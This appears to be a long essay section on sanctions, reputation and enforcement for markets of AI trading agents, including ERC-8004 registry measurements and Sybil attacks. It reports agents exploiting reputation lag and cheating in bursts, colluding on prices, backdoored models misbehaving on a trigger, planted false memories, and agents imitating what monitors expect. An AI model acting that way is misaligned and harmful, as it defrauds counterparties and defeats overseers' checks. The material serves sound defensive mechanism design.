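For software agents, the leading eight imply that each entry should include what the agent did, who its partner was, and what the partner's record showed at that moment. In a fast market, observers may not all have the same version of that record. If C refuses D because of a report that arrived a millisecond earlier, an observer with an older copy of D's record sees an unprovoked defection.

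Marketplaces can avoid part of this problem by recording declined deals separately from broken ones. In the biologists' model, refusing to help is the only way to defect. But a data seller can decline to trade with a known cheat without breaking a deal, and a registry shouldn't count that against the seller.

### When agents hold different opinions

The leading eight work well when everyone agrees on who is in good standing, but a single missed observation can make honest agents stop cooperating with each other. Suppose C sees D cheat but E does not. C refuses to cooperate with D. E still rates D as good, so it marks C as bad and refuses to cooperate with C. Other agents that rate C as good then mark E as bad.

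Such disagreements need not be rare. Two observers that each independently misread 5% of deals disagree about 9.5% of them. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2011) points out that earlier models allowed players to act without knowing a partner's reputation, but neglected that the observers who assign reputations may not know it either.

*Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (2023) examines one remedy, which is to replace the labels "good" and "bad" with graded scores. If agents cooperate with anyone who scores at least 5 out of 10, a partner with a score of 9 can receive one mistaken bad report and still be treated as cooperative. Later observations can then correct the score before anyone retaliates.

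A public record is another remedy. Every agent reads the same entry, so mistakes no longer split the market into hostile groups. But a false entry misleads every agent at once, so it matters a great deal who can write to the record.

### Evidence from human markets

The Maghribi traders are the best-known historical example of cooperation through reputation. They were eleventh-century Jewish merchants around the Mediterranean who relied on agents abroad to sell their goods. In Greif's account, members of the group wrote to one another about their agents' conduct. They hired only other members, and refused to hire anyone who had cheated one of them until he paid compensation. A member who cheated a known cheat was not treated as a cheat himself, which is also the rule under the leading eight.

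Edwards and Ogilvie dispute this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012). They argue that the surviving documents show merchants using courts and contain little evidence of collective boycotts. Greif has rejected their reading. The case therefore only weakly supports the claim that reputation can replace legal enforcement.

Online markets provide clearer measurements. Hu and colleagues note that eBay sellers with strong histories get higher prices. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), which they cite, Resnick and colleagues had an established seller offer matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for those under his usual name. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2010), Cabral and Hortaçsu found that a seller's weekly sales growth fell from about +5% to −8% after the first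 negative review.

Ratings can also become less informative. Hu and colleagues report that nearly all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars, and they cite research that attributes much of the rise in online ratings to laxer standards. When almost everyone has a high score, a cheat can look much like an honest seller. This makes cheating harder to detect, which undermines cooperation here as it does between repeat partners.

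### ERC-8004, a public registry for AI agents

ERC-8004 is an open standard for recording the identities and reputations of AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft in August 2025, and the system launched on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. It has three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token. The token points to a file that describes the agent, its services and how to reach them. An owner can transfer the token to someone else.
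- The reputation registry stores feedback. A reviewer submits a number and up to two tags that say what it measures, such as "uptime", and may attach a file with proof of payment. Other agents can then request the average score from the reviewers they select.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might repeat the job with its own deposit at risk, or supply a cryptographic proof that the right model ran.

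In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation entry on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry operating on any of the three.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
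| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal of flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders, and hardly any feedback included evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there normally use.

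They flagged reviewers whose accounts traced back to the same first source of funds. This suggests that the reviewers are connected but doesn't prove it, because a company that pays its users' first fees could also make unrelated people look connected. In the largest groups, however, reviewers moved from agent to agent giving the same scores and tags, which looks much more like automated rating than independent opinion.

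The averages are easy to distort. Reviewers can submit almost any number, and the registry mixes ratings out of 100 with other quantities, such as revenue in dollars. The most-reviewed agent averaged 99.9 over 1,552 reviews, and a single entry of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero. Limiting scores to 0–100 would prevent this, but the median agent would still need only one extra top rating to pass 90. On Base, that rating costs 1/259 of the median amount that agents had received in payments.

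Some of these weaknesses were foreseeable. An earlier specification, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, warned of Sybil attacks, in which one party uses many false identities, and left it to other developers to build systems for judging reviewers. It also required the rated agent to authorise each reviewer in advance. The deployed registry dropped that rule and lets anyone except the agent's owner or operators leave feedback.

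The measurements cover less than four months of a new system, so they are better evidence about cheap, unverified reviews than about reputation in general. Growth in registrations is also inconclusive. An updated count in *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reached 530,266 across 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026, but anyone can register, and the count shows signs of mass registration. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found limited evidence of agents systematically rating one another.

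Payment histories may be a better basis for ratings, because faking them costs money. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 66 million payments by agents, worth $6.1 million and averaging about nine cents each. They rated a provider by the chains of payments linking it to providers and buyers that the prospective customer already trusts. Fake accounts that pay only one another have no such link. In simulated attacks involving 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent. By the researchers' measure, manipulating these ratings was about 23 times as hard as manipulating a standard method based on similar buyers' choices.

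A buyer can't tell from even a good score how much it can safely risk on one deal. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that an agent that decides to pay directly from a public score may put any amount of money at risk, because the registry doesn't limit the loss.

### What an agent can gain before its record updates

A record deters cheating only after news of the cheating has reached the next partner. Suppose that an agent makes 100 deals a second, gains an extra cent each time it cheats, and has a record that updates after 60 seconds. It can take

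100 × 60 × $0.01 = $60

before the record warns anyone. To deter the agent, the future value of its good record must exceed $60.

The losses from a bad record may add up quickly. An agent that makes a hundred deals a second and loses a tenth of a cent on each would lose $60 in ten minutes. If it expects to trade for more than ten minutes after the update, it does better by staying honest, but if its operator is about to shut it down, it does better by cheating.

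Doubling the pace of trade would double both the $60 and the later losses, so the break-even time would still be ten minutes. More generally, honesty pays when

m × L > g × T,

where g is the gain from each cheat, T is the delay, m is the loss on each later deal and L is the time for which the agent expects to keep trading after the update. The number of deals per second cancels out.

It cancels only if the agent trades at a steady pace. Suppose the agent normally makes one deal a second but can speed up to 100 when it decides to cheat. It still takes $60 in the first minute, but a bad record now costs it only a tenth of a cent a second. Honesty pays only if the agent expects to trade for almost 17 more hours. Sudden bursts are therefore more dangerous than fast trading itself.

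In *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, Sirur and Muller (2022) simulated a cheater in a network of 400 users who passed on what they knew about it. Each user refused to deal with the cheater after hearing of five more dishonest deals than honest ones. If news had spread instantly, a cheater that never dealt honestly could have succeeded only five times. With delays, it could approach 2,000 successes, or five per user. Its success rose most steeply when it acted about as often as all the users together exchanged news.

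An attacker could do more damage by using honest deals strategically. Mixing them with cheats brought only about one extra success per honest deal. It was more effective to complete all the honest deals first, wait for word of them to spread, and then cheat as fast as possible. By Sirur and Muller's formula, 64 honest deals raise the theoretical maximum from 2,000 cheats to 27,600, because every user has heard of all 64 but knows only of the cheats it suffered itself. Human sellers show a milder version of this pattern. Cabral and Hortaçsu found that eBay sellers received more negative feedback than usual just before they left the market.

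A delay of 60 seconds is optimistic for many goods, because a buyer may need hours to discover that a data set is worthless, even if the ledger updates quickly. Pooling reports over an hour can help two long-term partners tell cheating from bad luck, as the previous section showed, but among strangers an hour's delay would let the agent in this example take $3,600.

Faster reporting is the most direct remedy. *The Reputation Lag Attack*, an earlier paper by Sirur and Muller, used a formal model to prove that more frequent communication between users always hurts the attacker on average. It also proved that if old deals never lose weight, the attacker's best order of actions is to build a good reputation, wait and then cheat. Giving recent conduct more weight would weaken that strategy.

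A marketplace can also limit how many deals an agent may make between updates. With a limit of 1,000, the agent in the example could take at most $10 before its record was updated. The limit would also slow honest agents, so a marketplace might raise it as an agent's expected future business grows. Completing many small deals should not be enough to raise the limit, since a patient cheat would complete them too.

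## Coercive sanctions and who should impose them

The main argument for sanctions is that they can deter an agent with no future business. An agent whose operator will shut it down in a minute has little reason to protect its reputation and no reason to fear losing a partner, but it may still have a deposit to lose or a principal who can pay a fine.

### The deterrence condition

A sanction deters defection when

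p × F > g,

where p is the chance that the enforcer detects and punishes a defection, F is the penalty, and g is what the agent gains by defecting. If cheating earns an extra cent and the enforcer catches one cheat in five, the penalty must exceed 5 cents. The discount factor matters only if the penalty comes late.

This version assumes that honest agents never pay. If they face the penalty by mistake with probability f, cheating raises an agent's risk only from f to p, and the condition becomes

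(p − f) × F > g.

In the same example, a false-positive rate of 10% doubles the necessary penalty to 10 cents.

An enforcer can't collect a fine larger than what it can seize from the agent or its principal, which limits how much money it can save by checking rarely and fining heavily. If it can seize at most $1 and each defection gains the agent one cent, it has to catch at least one defection in a hundred to remove the expected profit.

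### Stakes, escrow, rate limits and exclusion

Four mechanisms apply the condition to software agents.

| Mechanism | How it works | Effect on the condition | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | The agent makes a deposit in advance and forfeits it for cheating | Raises F | The penalty can't exceed the deposit |
| Escrow | A third party holds the goods or payment until they pass a check | Lowers g | Bad goods may pass the check |
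| Rate limit | The marketplace caps an agent's deals in a given time | Lowers g | Honest agents slow down too |
| Exclusion | The marketplace bars the agent | Sets F equal to the agent's lost future profit | An agent about to leave loses nothing |

Escrow can make honesty the better choice even when two agents meet only once. In the data swap, the agents could send their files to an escrow program that releases both files if both pass its checks and otherwise releases neither. An honest agent earns 1 with an honest partner, while a cheat earns 2 if its filler passes and 0 if it fails, so honesty earns more once the checks catch more than half of the filler. If they catch only 30%, a cheat earns 1.4 on average, and a stake of more than 1.33, forfeited when the filler is caught, removes the advantage.

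A stake has to cover everything an agent could gain before anyone reacts. The fast trader in the previous section could take $60 before its record updated. If the enforcer traces 80% of such bursts, the stake must exceed $75. Locking up that sum at 5% interest costs $3.75 a year, which most operators could afford. But an agent that takes $60 in each of 100 marketplaces, all relying on the same deposit, gains $6,000. Either the stake has to grow with the total the agent could take, or a rate limit has to keep that total within what the stake covers.

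The deposit must also stay locked long enough for buyers to detect cheating. If buyers need a day to discover that a data set is worthless, a seller that can withdraw its deposit after an hour can cheat without losing it.

All four mechanisms leave open who decides that an agent has cheated, and who bears the cost of punishing it.

### Punishment by peers

The simplest option is for agents to sanction one another. The best evidence on how this works among people comes from laboratory studies of shared resources, such as fisheries and forests. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared groups that could make agreements, groups that could fine one another, and groups that could do both.

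Each of eight subjects divided tokens between a safe investment and a common resource, whose return fell as the group used it more heavily. The group earned most if it put a total of 36 tokens into the resource, but self-interested players would put in 64. In the sanctioning experiments, a subject could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another subject 10 to 80 cents. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) gives the results for the version with 25 tokens each, where the temptation to overuse the resource was strongest. The 90% figure in the table comes from Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009).

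| What subjects could do | Share of maximum earnings | Share after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | no fines |
| Talk before every round | 62% | no fines |
| Fine, without talking | 39% | gains wiped out |
| Talk once, then fine | 85% | 69% |
| Talk, and adopt their own system of fines | 93% | 90% |

Fines without discussion improved behaviour, but the subjects spent the whole benefit on punishing each other. Fines worked much better when they enforced an agreement the group had already reached.

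The last row probably overstates the benefit of self-made rules. Its subjects had taken part in earlier experiments, and only four of the six groups adopted their own fines. The other two groups reached 56%, and their members broke the joint plan 42% of the time, compared with 4% in the four that adopted fines. Groups willing to agree on fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

Public goods experiments show a similar pattern. Ostrom cites work by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) in which punishers typically targeted people who contributed little. Each of four players received 20 units and could contribute any number to a common project. Every unit contributed returned 0.4 to each of the four, so it cost the giver 0.6 and gave the other three 1.2 in total. Players could then pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups so that nobody met the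 same person twice. Punishers therefore could not gain if the offender later contributed more, yet many subjects paid to punish.

Game theory predicts that players would not punish cheats, because punishment costs the punisher but benefits everyone, so each player would rather leave it to others. If punishing a cheat costs 5 cents and saves a market of 1,000 agents $1 in later losses, each agent gains a tenth of a cent, and none has a financial reason to punish. People seem to do it partly out of anger. In the experiments that allowed only talk, Ostrom reports, a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make a defector cooperate again.

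An agent that only maximises its principal's income has no motive to punish others at its own expense. Its developer could program it to punish, but the principal would then pay for punishment that benefits the whole market, and a competitor could save money by switching the feature off. Lowering the cost of punishment would help. Ostrom's subjects fined others more often when the fee for doing so was low and when the fine was large relative to the fee. A program can file a complaint at almost no cost.

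Making punishment easy also makes retaliation easy. Some subjects who had been fined didn't know who had fined them, so they retaliated by fining the people who had used the common resource least, reasoning that the most cooperative members were the most likely punishers. Ostrom calls this "blind revenge". It accounted for only a few of the fines, but an operator could automate it. An agent that always retaliates against suspected complainants might soon receive very few complaints, whatever it does.

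Hiding the complainant's name gives only partial protection, because the accused can still guess who complained, as Ostrom's subjects did. It also makes false complaints safer to file, so a dishonest agent could use them to get its rivals fined.

### Graduated sanctions

Ostrom and her colleagues also examined case studies of groups that had managed a forest, fishery or irrigation system for long periods. They found none that used grim trigger. These groups generally used graduated sanctions, which start very low and become heavier if the same user keeps breaking the rules. They also had monitors who were either users themselves or answerable to the users, and quick, inexpensive ways to settle disputes.

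A later review of more than 100 studies, which Ostrom cites, found that two-thirds supported her full list of principles. This is moderately strong evidence for the principles as a set, but weaker evidence for graduated sanctions alone, because successful groups tended to follow most of the principles at once.

A small first penalty does little harm if it is imposed by mistake, and it shows other users that someone is watching. But it relies on the offender staying to face a larger one. A software agent may be gone within the hour, unlike a fisherman who lives in the village and will be there next season. For agents that could leave at any moment, even the first penalty has to satisfy the deterrence condition.

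Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, proposes Ostrom's principles for aligning AI agents inside firms with the organisation's interests. Warnings may need the most adaptation. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, points out that many agents keep no memory between interactions, so they may not remember a warning. Johnson's protocol for shared knowledge bases therefore enforces sanctions by limiting what agents can access. It also distinguishes broken agents from hostile ones. Johnson's simulation of 100 agents never triggered the graduated sanctions, so it gives no evidence of how well they work.

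### A specialised enforcer

Agents are tempted to leave punishing cheats to others. Pooled punishment avoids this by having each agent pay a fee in advance into a fund that pays an enforcer. If 1,000 agents each pay a cent an hour, the enforcer has $10 an hour to work with. A marketplace operator can easily check who has paid and refuse entry to the rest, whereas detecting which agents had failed to punish a cheat would be much harder.

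The disadvantage of the fund is that agents pay into it even when nobody cheats. If peers could punish a cheat for 5 cents, the fund, which costs $10 an hour, would be cheaper only above 200 punishments an hour. Peer punishment may therefore suit small groups in which cheating is rare, if members can be relied on to punish cheats.

Pooled punishment also creates a risk that the enforcer will keep the fees and do nothing. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse what would prevent this. In their model, a producer who cooperates gives up some of its own payoff to benefit the other producers and the enforcer. The enforcer can give up some of its own payoff to punish a producer who stops cooperating.

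The arrangement that sustains the most cooperation, if punishment is effective enough, works as follows:

1. A producer defects.
2. The enforcer punishes that producer once, as harshly as it is willing to.
3. Everyone returns to cooperation in the next period.
4. If the enforcer fails to punish, all producers stop cooperating for good, and the enforcer loses everything it gained from their cooperation.

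Specialised enforcement thus controls the producers, and the community controls the enforcer.

Patience makes this arrangement much stronger than a general boycott. For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the others' cooperation is worth 1 a period to each producer and to the enforcer. Under grim trigger, a producer must give something up in every period to keep a benefit in every later period, so it will give up at most 0.9 a period. The enforcer gives something up only once per punishment but keeps all its future benefits, which are worth 9, so it will give up as much as 9 to punish a cheat. If each unit the enforcer gives up takes one unit from the cheat, the threat can make a producer give up as much as 9 to cooperate, ten times as much as under grim trigger.

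Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that adding a boycott to the enforcer's punishment can backfire. A boycott reduces the future cooperation that rewards the enforcer for punishing, so the enforcer punishes less. When each unit of the enforcer's effort reduces the cheat's payoff by at least one unit, the weaker punishment outweighs the effect of the boycott. When punishment is less effective, some community enforcement helps, and the best form excludes only the cheat.

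Spreading the punishment over several periods doesn't help either. A producer still facing punishment is less willing to resume cooperation, and a single harsh penalty followed by full cooperation deters at least as well.

The case for an enforcer is stronger when the group is larger, its members are more patient and punishment is more effective. In the model, a group of ten with a discount factor of 0.9 is better off without an enforcer if a dollar spent on enforcement costs the cheat about a cent or less. Seizing a deposit is far more effective, since it costs a marketplace almost nothing and may cost the cheat a lot.

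An enforcer also makes the market less fragile than it is under contagion. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's arrangement, the market collapses only if a producer slips and the enforcer fails to respond. If each happens independently once in 1,000 times, both happen together once in a million.

These results depend on producers noticing when the enforcer fails to punish and being willing to stop cooperating in response. Acemoglu and Wolitzky extend the main result to agents that see only their own deals and their partners' most recent deals, provided that the enforcer sees all deals and agents do not single out particular partners. But when a marketplace's users have no alternative, its operator has much less reason to fear that they will stop cooperating, and may misuse its position as well as neglect its duties.

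Field evidence also suggests caution about outside enforcers. According to Ostrom, many developing countries nationalised their land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Local rules lost their legal force, and the governments lacked the money and staff to monitor use, so in practice anyone could take what they liked. A study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal found higher crop yields in systems that farmers had built from mud, rock and timber than in modern concrete ones run by national agencies.

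The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to. Ostrom's successful groups often had specialised monitors too, but the monitors answered to the users. The enforcer in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model behaves well for a similar reason. A fast market with deposits probably needs a specialised enforcer, because few agents will volunteer to punish. The users should be able to replace that enforcer.

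### Wrongful sanctions at high speed

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 wrongful sanctions over a million honest deals. A single agent that makes 100 deals a second completes a million in less than three hours. If there are also 1,000 dishonest deals and the enforcer catches 90% of them, it imposes 900 correct sanctions and 1,000 wrongful ones, so more than half of all sanctions fall on honest conduct.

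The harm depends on the size of the penalty. With the smallest fine that deters cheating, an honest agent loses an average of g × f/(p − f) per deal. Weaker detection requires a heavier fine, which increases this loss. If a cheat gains a cent and the enforcer catches 90% of cheats, an honest agent loses about a thousandth of a cent per deal. If the enforcer catches only 1%, the fine has to exceed $1.11 and the loss rises to about a ninth of a cent, which could be more than the agent earns from the deal.

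If agents were excluded after a single flag, the market would expel most of its honest members within ten seconds at 100 deals per agent per second. An honest agent has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 deals without a false alarm.

Graduated penalties can prevent this. One rule would exclude an agent only if it receives ten flags in a block of 1,000 deals. An honest agent averages one flag per block and would reach ten about once in nine million blocks, which is nearly three years of continuous trading at 100 deals a second. An agent that cheats in a tenth of its deals would typically reach ten flags after about 110 deals.

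A more careful agent that cheated once in 200 deals would stay below the limit in about 95% of blocks. The market can counter this with a small fine for every flag. A fine of 1.2 cents is enough to remove the one-cent gain, and it costs an honest agent about a thousandth of a cent per deal. It also stops an agent that is about to leave from exploiting a free warning.

The calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but a faulty connection or a changed file format could produce dozens in a row for the same honest agent. The marketplace could use Johnson's distinction between broken and hostile agents by pausing an agent that suddenly starts failing and testing it before imposing any penalty.

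Warnings have to take effect as quickly as the agents trade. If an agent makes 100 deals a second and its operator reads a warning an hour after it arrives, the agent has already made 360,000 more deals. A useful warning would therefore slow the agent automatically while its operator investigates.

Appeals can correct mistakes that automatic rules miss, but people can't hear every appeal. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per case, the 1,000 wrongful sanctions above would take 167 hours to review. The agent in the example generates that many in less than three hours, so it alone would keep 60 reviewers busy around the clock, and cheats would appeal too. A workable system might have a program repeat the original check first, charge a fee that successful appellants get back, and keep human review for large penalties. Fines are also easier to reverse than exclusion, because a marketplace can hold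 a disputed fine in escrow and return it but can't easily restore the business that an agent lost while excluded.

### Sanctions against collusion

Sanctions may also be needed to stop agents from cooperating, when they do so at other people's expense. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, examine how measures against cartels and bid-rigging could apply to AI agents. They describe three kinds of sanction:

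- Reward or score penalties lower the payoff that a learning agent receives for collusive behaviour, or the trust score that brings it valuable deals.
- Capability sanctions take away tools, memory or means of communication.
- Participation sanctions restrict access to other agents. They range from confinement to low-value deals, through temporary removal, to a permanent ban.

The evidence for coercive sanctions is thin. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations by Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in which pricing algorithms on competing platforms learned to keep prices high without any agreement. A penalty for charging more than the market average sharply reduced collusion, and a large penalty nearly eliminated it. But Chica, Guo and Lerman built the penalty into the algorithms' learning rule. A marketplace can't do that to agents that someone else has trained, so it would have to rely on fines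 or restrictions.

Regulators also fight cartels by rewarding the first member to confess. The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a European fine of about €1.2 billion this way. Idowu and colleagues suggest similar immunity for agents that report collusion, and bounties for agents that detect it in others. These incentives would raise the chance of detection and give agents a financial reason to help enforce the rules. They could also encourage false reports, and colluding agents might take turns confessing to collect the reward.

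Agents are harder to punish for joint conduct than for individual cheating because the enforcer has to decide whom to blame. When an Australian court dealt with a cartel of waste companies, it could identify the chief executives responsible and ban them from managing corporations for five years. With AI agents, high prices may emerge from how several of them react to one another, and Idowu and colleagues note that such an outcome is extremely difficult to trace to particular parts of a model or its training. Responsibility could also lie with the developer, the platform or the company that deployed the agent.

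Sanctions deter less when the enforcer has to guess who cheated. Suppose it can tell only that at least one of two agents, A and B, cheated, and it fines one of them at random. If B is honest, A risks a fine only by cheating, and because that risk is 50%, a fine of more than twice the gain from cheating deters it. If B is already cheating, A faces the same 50% risk whatever it does, so the fine gives it no reason to stay honest.

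The enforcer also has to decide whether the agents did anything wrong. Two agents that charge the same price may have colluded, or they may run on the same model and have made the same calculation. Idowu and colleagues warn that heavy penalties for every sign of coordination would deter useful cooperation, and that in new markets nobody may know what normal competition looks like.

They also suggest hiding agents' identities, shuffling their partners, delaying or pooling information about what others did, and replacing repeated dealings with single ones. These measures make it harder for a cartel to police its members, but they would have the same side effect of removing much of what honest agents need for trust and reputation. A marketplace would therefore do better to use them only where collusion is the greater danger, such as in auctions and price-setting.

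## Whether penalties can bind an agent that can be copied, altered or replaced

### Free names and the distrust of newcomers

A cheat that can freely take a new name also escapes its bad record. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much this harms everyone else. In their model, a large population pairs up at random each period and plays the data-swap game with the payoffs used earlier. Some players leave after each period and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done.

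If names are permanent, players can deter cheating by cooperating with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous period. If players can change names freely, one can defect, gain an extra 1, and return as a newcomer. The others can't tell this player from a real newcomer, so they have to treat all newcomers badly enough to make a new name unattractive.

Friedman and Resnick call their solution "paying your dues". Two veterans in good standing cooperate, and so do two newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects about half the time. The newcomer gets −1 instead of 1 from each such defection, a loss of 2. An agent that takes a new name therefore loses 1 on average, which cancels the gain from cheating once. The veteran gains only half of what the newcomer loses, so each arrival reduces the community's total payoff by about half a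 unit.

If a share α of the players leaves each period, the average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under full cooperation. The loss is 0.5% if players stay for 100 periods on average, but 11% if they stay for five. Easily replaced names are therefore a much bigger problem in a market of short-lived agents.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than one in which veterans take from newcomers. Veterans must earn enough more than newcomers to discourage renaming, and taking from newcomers is the least wasteful way to create that gap. Distrusting newcomers only after someone has defected would help little, because with so many players somebody defects by mistake in almost every period, and newcomers would nearly always face distrust.

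### Many names at once

Sybil attacks are also easier when agents can easily create new names. Suppose a buyer asks five agents to check a data set and accepts the majority verdict. If the seller secretly runs three of them, it decides the result. Douceur shows in *The Sybil Attack* that such attacks are always possible without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic conditions.

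The only direct way to show that two names belong to different parties is to set a task that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Douceur proves four limits on such tests:

- A party with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants.
- Unless all names take the test at the same moment, one party can pass it again and again under different names.
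- If established names can vouch for new ones, a group large enough to supply the required vouchers can admit any number of false names.
- If participants run their tests at different times, even a weak party can present a different name to each group of them, and each group will vouch for a different name.

Copying software makes both problems worse. Fifty copies of an agent run themselves, so nobody has to find the time that running fifty accounts by hand would take. A copy also keeps all of the original's abilities and loses only its record. Computing power is also very unequal, and an agent on a phone may share a market with agents in a data centre.

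These results don't rule out every reputation system. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Cheng and Friedman (2005) that no useful reputation score can resist Sybil attacks if it is symmetric, meaning it treats all names alike and looks only at the pattern of ratings. But Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) note in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that Cheng and Friedman also found certain asymmetric mechanisms that do resist these attacks. The payment-based ratings of Ramji and colleagues are asymmetric, because each buyer starts from parties it already trusts. An agent that knows nobody has no such starting point, so newcomers are again at a disadvantage.

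### The argument that agents cannot have reputations

Hu and colleagues think that the difficulty goes beyond cheap names. They list eight conditions for reputation to work:

- The rated party persists over time.
- Its past conduct predicts its future conduct.
- The same parties deal with each other repeatedly.
- The rated party and the community both remember what happened.
- Third parties can observe conduct.
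- A bad reputation hurts the party that has it.
- New identities are expensive.
- Others learn from what happens to cheats.

Humans roughly meet these conditions, according to Hu and colleagues, because each has one body that lasts, suffers and can't be duplicated. They compare agents built on language models such as GPT or Claude to people with dissociative identity disorder, who have two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. Courts have never settled how to assign responsibility in such cases, even though the person still has a single body, which agents lack.

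The argument rests on four features of these agents.

**Agents have no fixed boundary.** An agent combines a model with instructions, memory, tools and control software, and its operator can change any of these while keeping the agent's name. ERC-8004, for example, attaches the agent's record to that name. Hu and colleagues reject the comparison between agent names and aircraft tail numbers, because a modified aircraft needs new certification and a modified agent doesn't. This is a strong objection to using old ratings as a forecast, since five hundred good reviews earned with one model are weak evidence of how its replacement will behave.

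**Agents have no stable character.** In one study that Hu and colleagues cite, giving a model a different persona raised the toxicity of its output up to sixfold. In another, therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times faster. Other models behaved well in tests but misbehaved when a trigger appeared, even after safety training. Some of this evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. The evidence shows that a good record can mislead, but not how often it would for an ordinary trading agent.

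**An agent's memory can be erased or altered.** Using a model doesn't change its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Whatever it learns from a penalty stays in its current context or in an external store, where the operator can erase it. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail" in which an agent told that it has been punished may express regret, but loses the lesson when its context resets. Outsiders can alter an agent's memory too. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories with 98.2% success using only queries.

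Detachable memory is a good reason to doubt that punishment can reform an agent, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can deter one. Deterrence doesn't require memory of past punishment. The agent, or the person who configures it, only has to consider the next penalty when choosing what to do, and an operator can state that penalty in the agent's instructions at the start of every session.

Shutting down a punished agent does not take it out of circulation, because its operator can simply start another copy. Someone can also clone a trusted agent by querying it many times and training a model on its answers, then alter the clone and benefit from its resemblance to the original. Hu and colleagues call this "fork laundering".

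They also answer several objections.

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Companies have no bodies, yet reputation works for them | Shareholders, executives and employees bear the losses |
| The operator can be held accountable | This works today, but will fail as chains of delegation lengthen and some agents have no operator |
| Ratings work in online shops | Manufacturers are liable for defects, and their products don't silently change |
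| Models are becoming safer and more stable | Good behaviour belongs to one configuration, which the operator can replace |
| Future models will keep learning | Constant learning makes past conduct a worse guide, and copying remains possible |
| Human identity is fluid too | Nobody can copy a human, run several at once or reset one to an earlier state |
| The medical comparison trivialises patients' suffering | It concerns the problem of accountability, not what patients experience |

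If corporate reputation works because people behind the company bear the consequences, an agent's reputation could work the same way whenever a principal bears the consequences of the agent's actions.

Hu and colleagues would instead constrain agents by protocol before they act, using what they call behavioural harnesses. A harness cryptographically ties an agent's identity to its exact configuration, and any change to that configuration triggers a new evaluation and resets the agent's reputation. It also monitors whether the agent does what its operator declared it would do. If the agent deviates, the protocol automatically restricts, isolates or stops it.

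Such constraints are especially useful because they don't depend on what the agent cares about. A $10 spending cap works even on an agent that no penalty would deter, and so do escrow and rate limits.

But a harness can stop only what a program can recognise. It can block a payment above the cap, but it can't easily detect that a correctly formatted data set is worthless. Stopping an agent also achieves little if its operator can start a copy, so the protocol has to recognise either the copy or the operator. The proposal also includes resetting an agent's reputation after a change, so it still seems to rely on reputation in a narrower form. Hu and colleagues present the proposal as a change of direction with open problems, such as agents learning to imitate the behaviour that the monitor expects.

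### Penalties that reach the principal

The economic reply is that a penalty only has to reach whoever controls the agent, even if the agent itself is indifferent to punishment. If cheating costs an operator more than it brings in, the operator has a reason to change the agent's instructions or use a different agent.

On this view, copying matters much less. If 1,000 copies act for one principal and each cheats once, the principal faces 1,000 possible fines. It may even help that agents are easy to alter, because an operator can correct a program faster than an employer can reform a dishonest employee.

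The weak point is finding the principal. If t is the chance of tracing a detected defection to someone who can pay, the deterrence condition becomes

p × t × F > g.

In the previous section's first example, a fine of more than 5 cents was enough. If the enforcer can trace only half of the cheats it detects, the fine must exceed 10 cents, and if it can trace only 1%, the fine must exceed $5.

Hu and colleagues expect tracing to become harder in three stages. In the first, today's stage, most agents have identifiable operators. In the second, agents hire other agents, and the human at the end of the chain may take the blame for conduct they barely controlled. In the third, some agents may have no principal, such as abandoned agents still running or agents that earn money and pay for their own computing.

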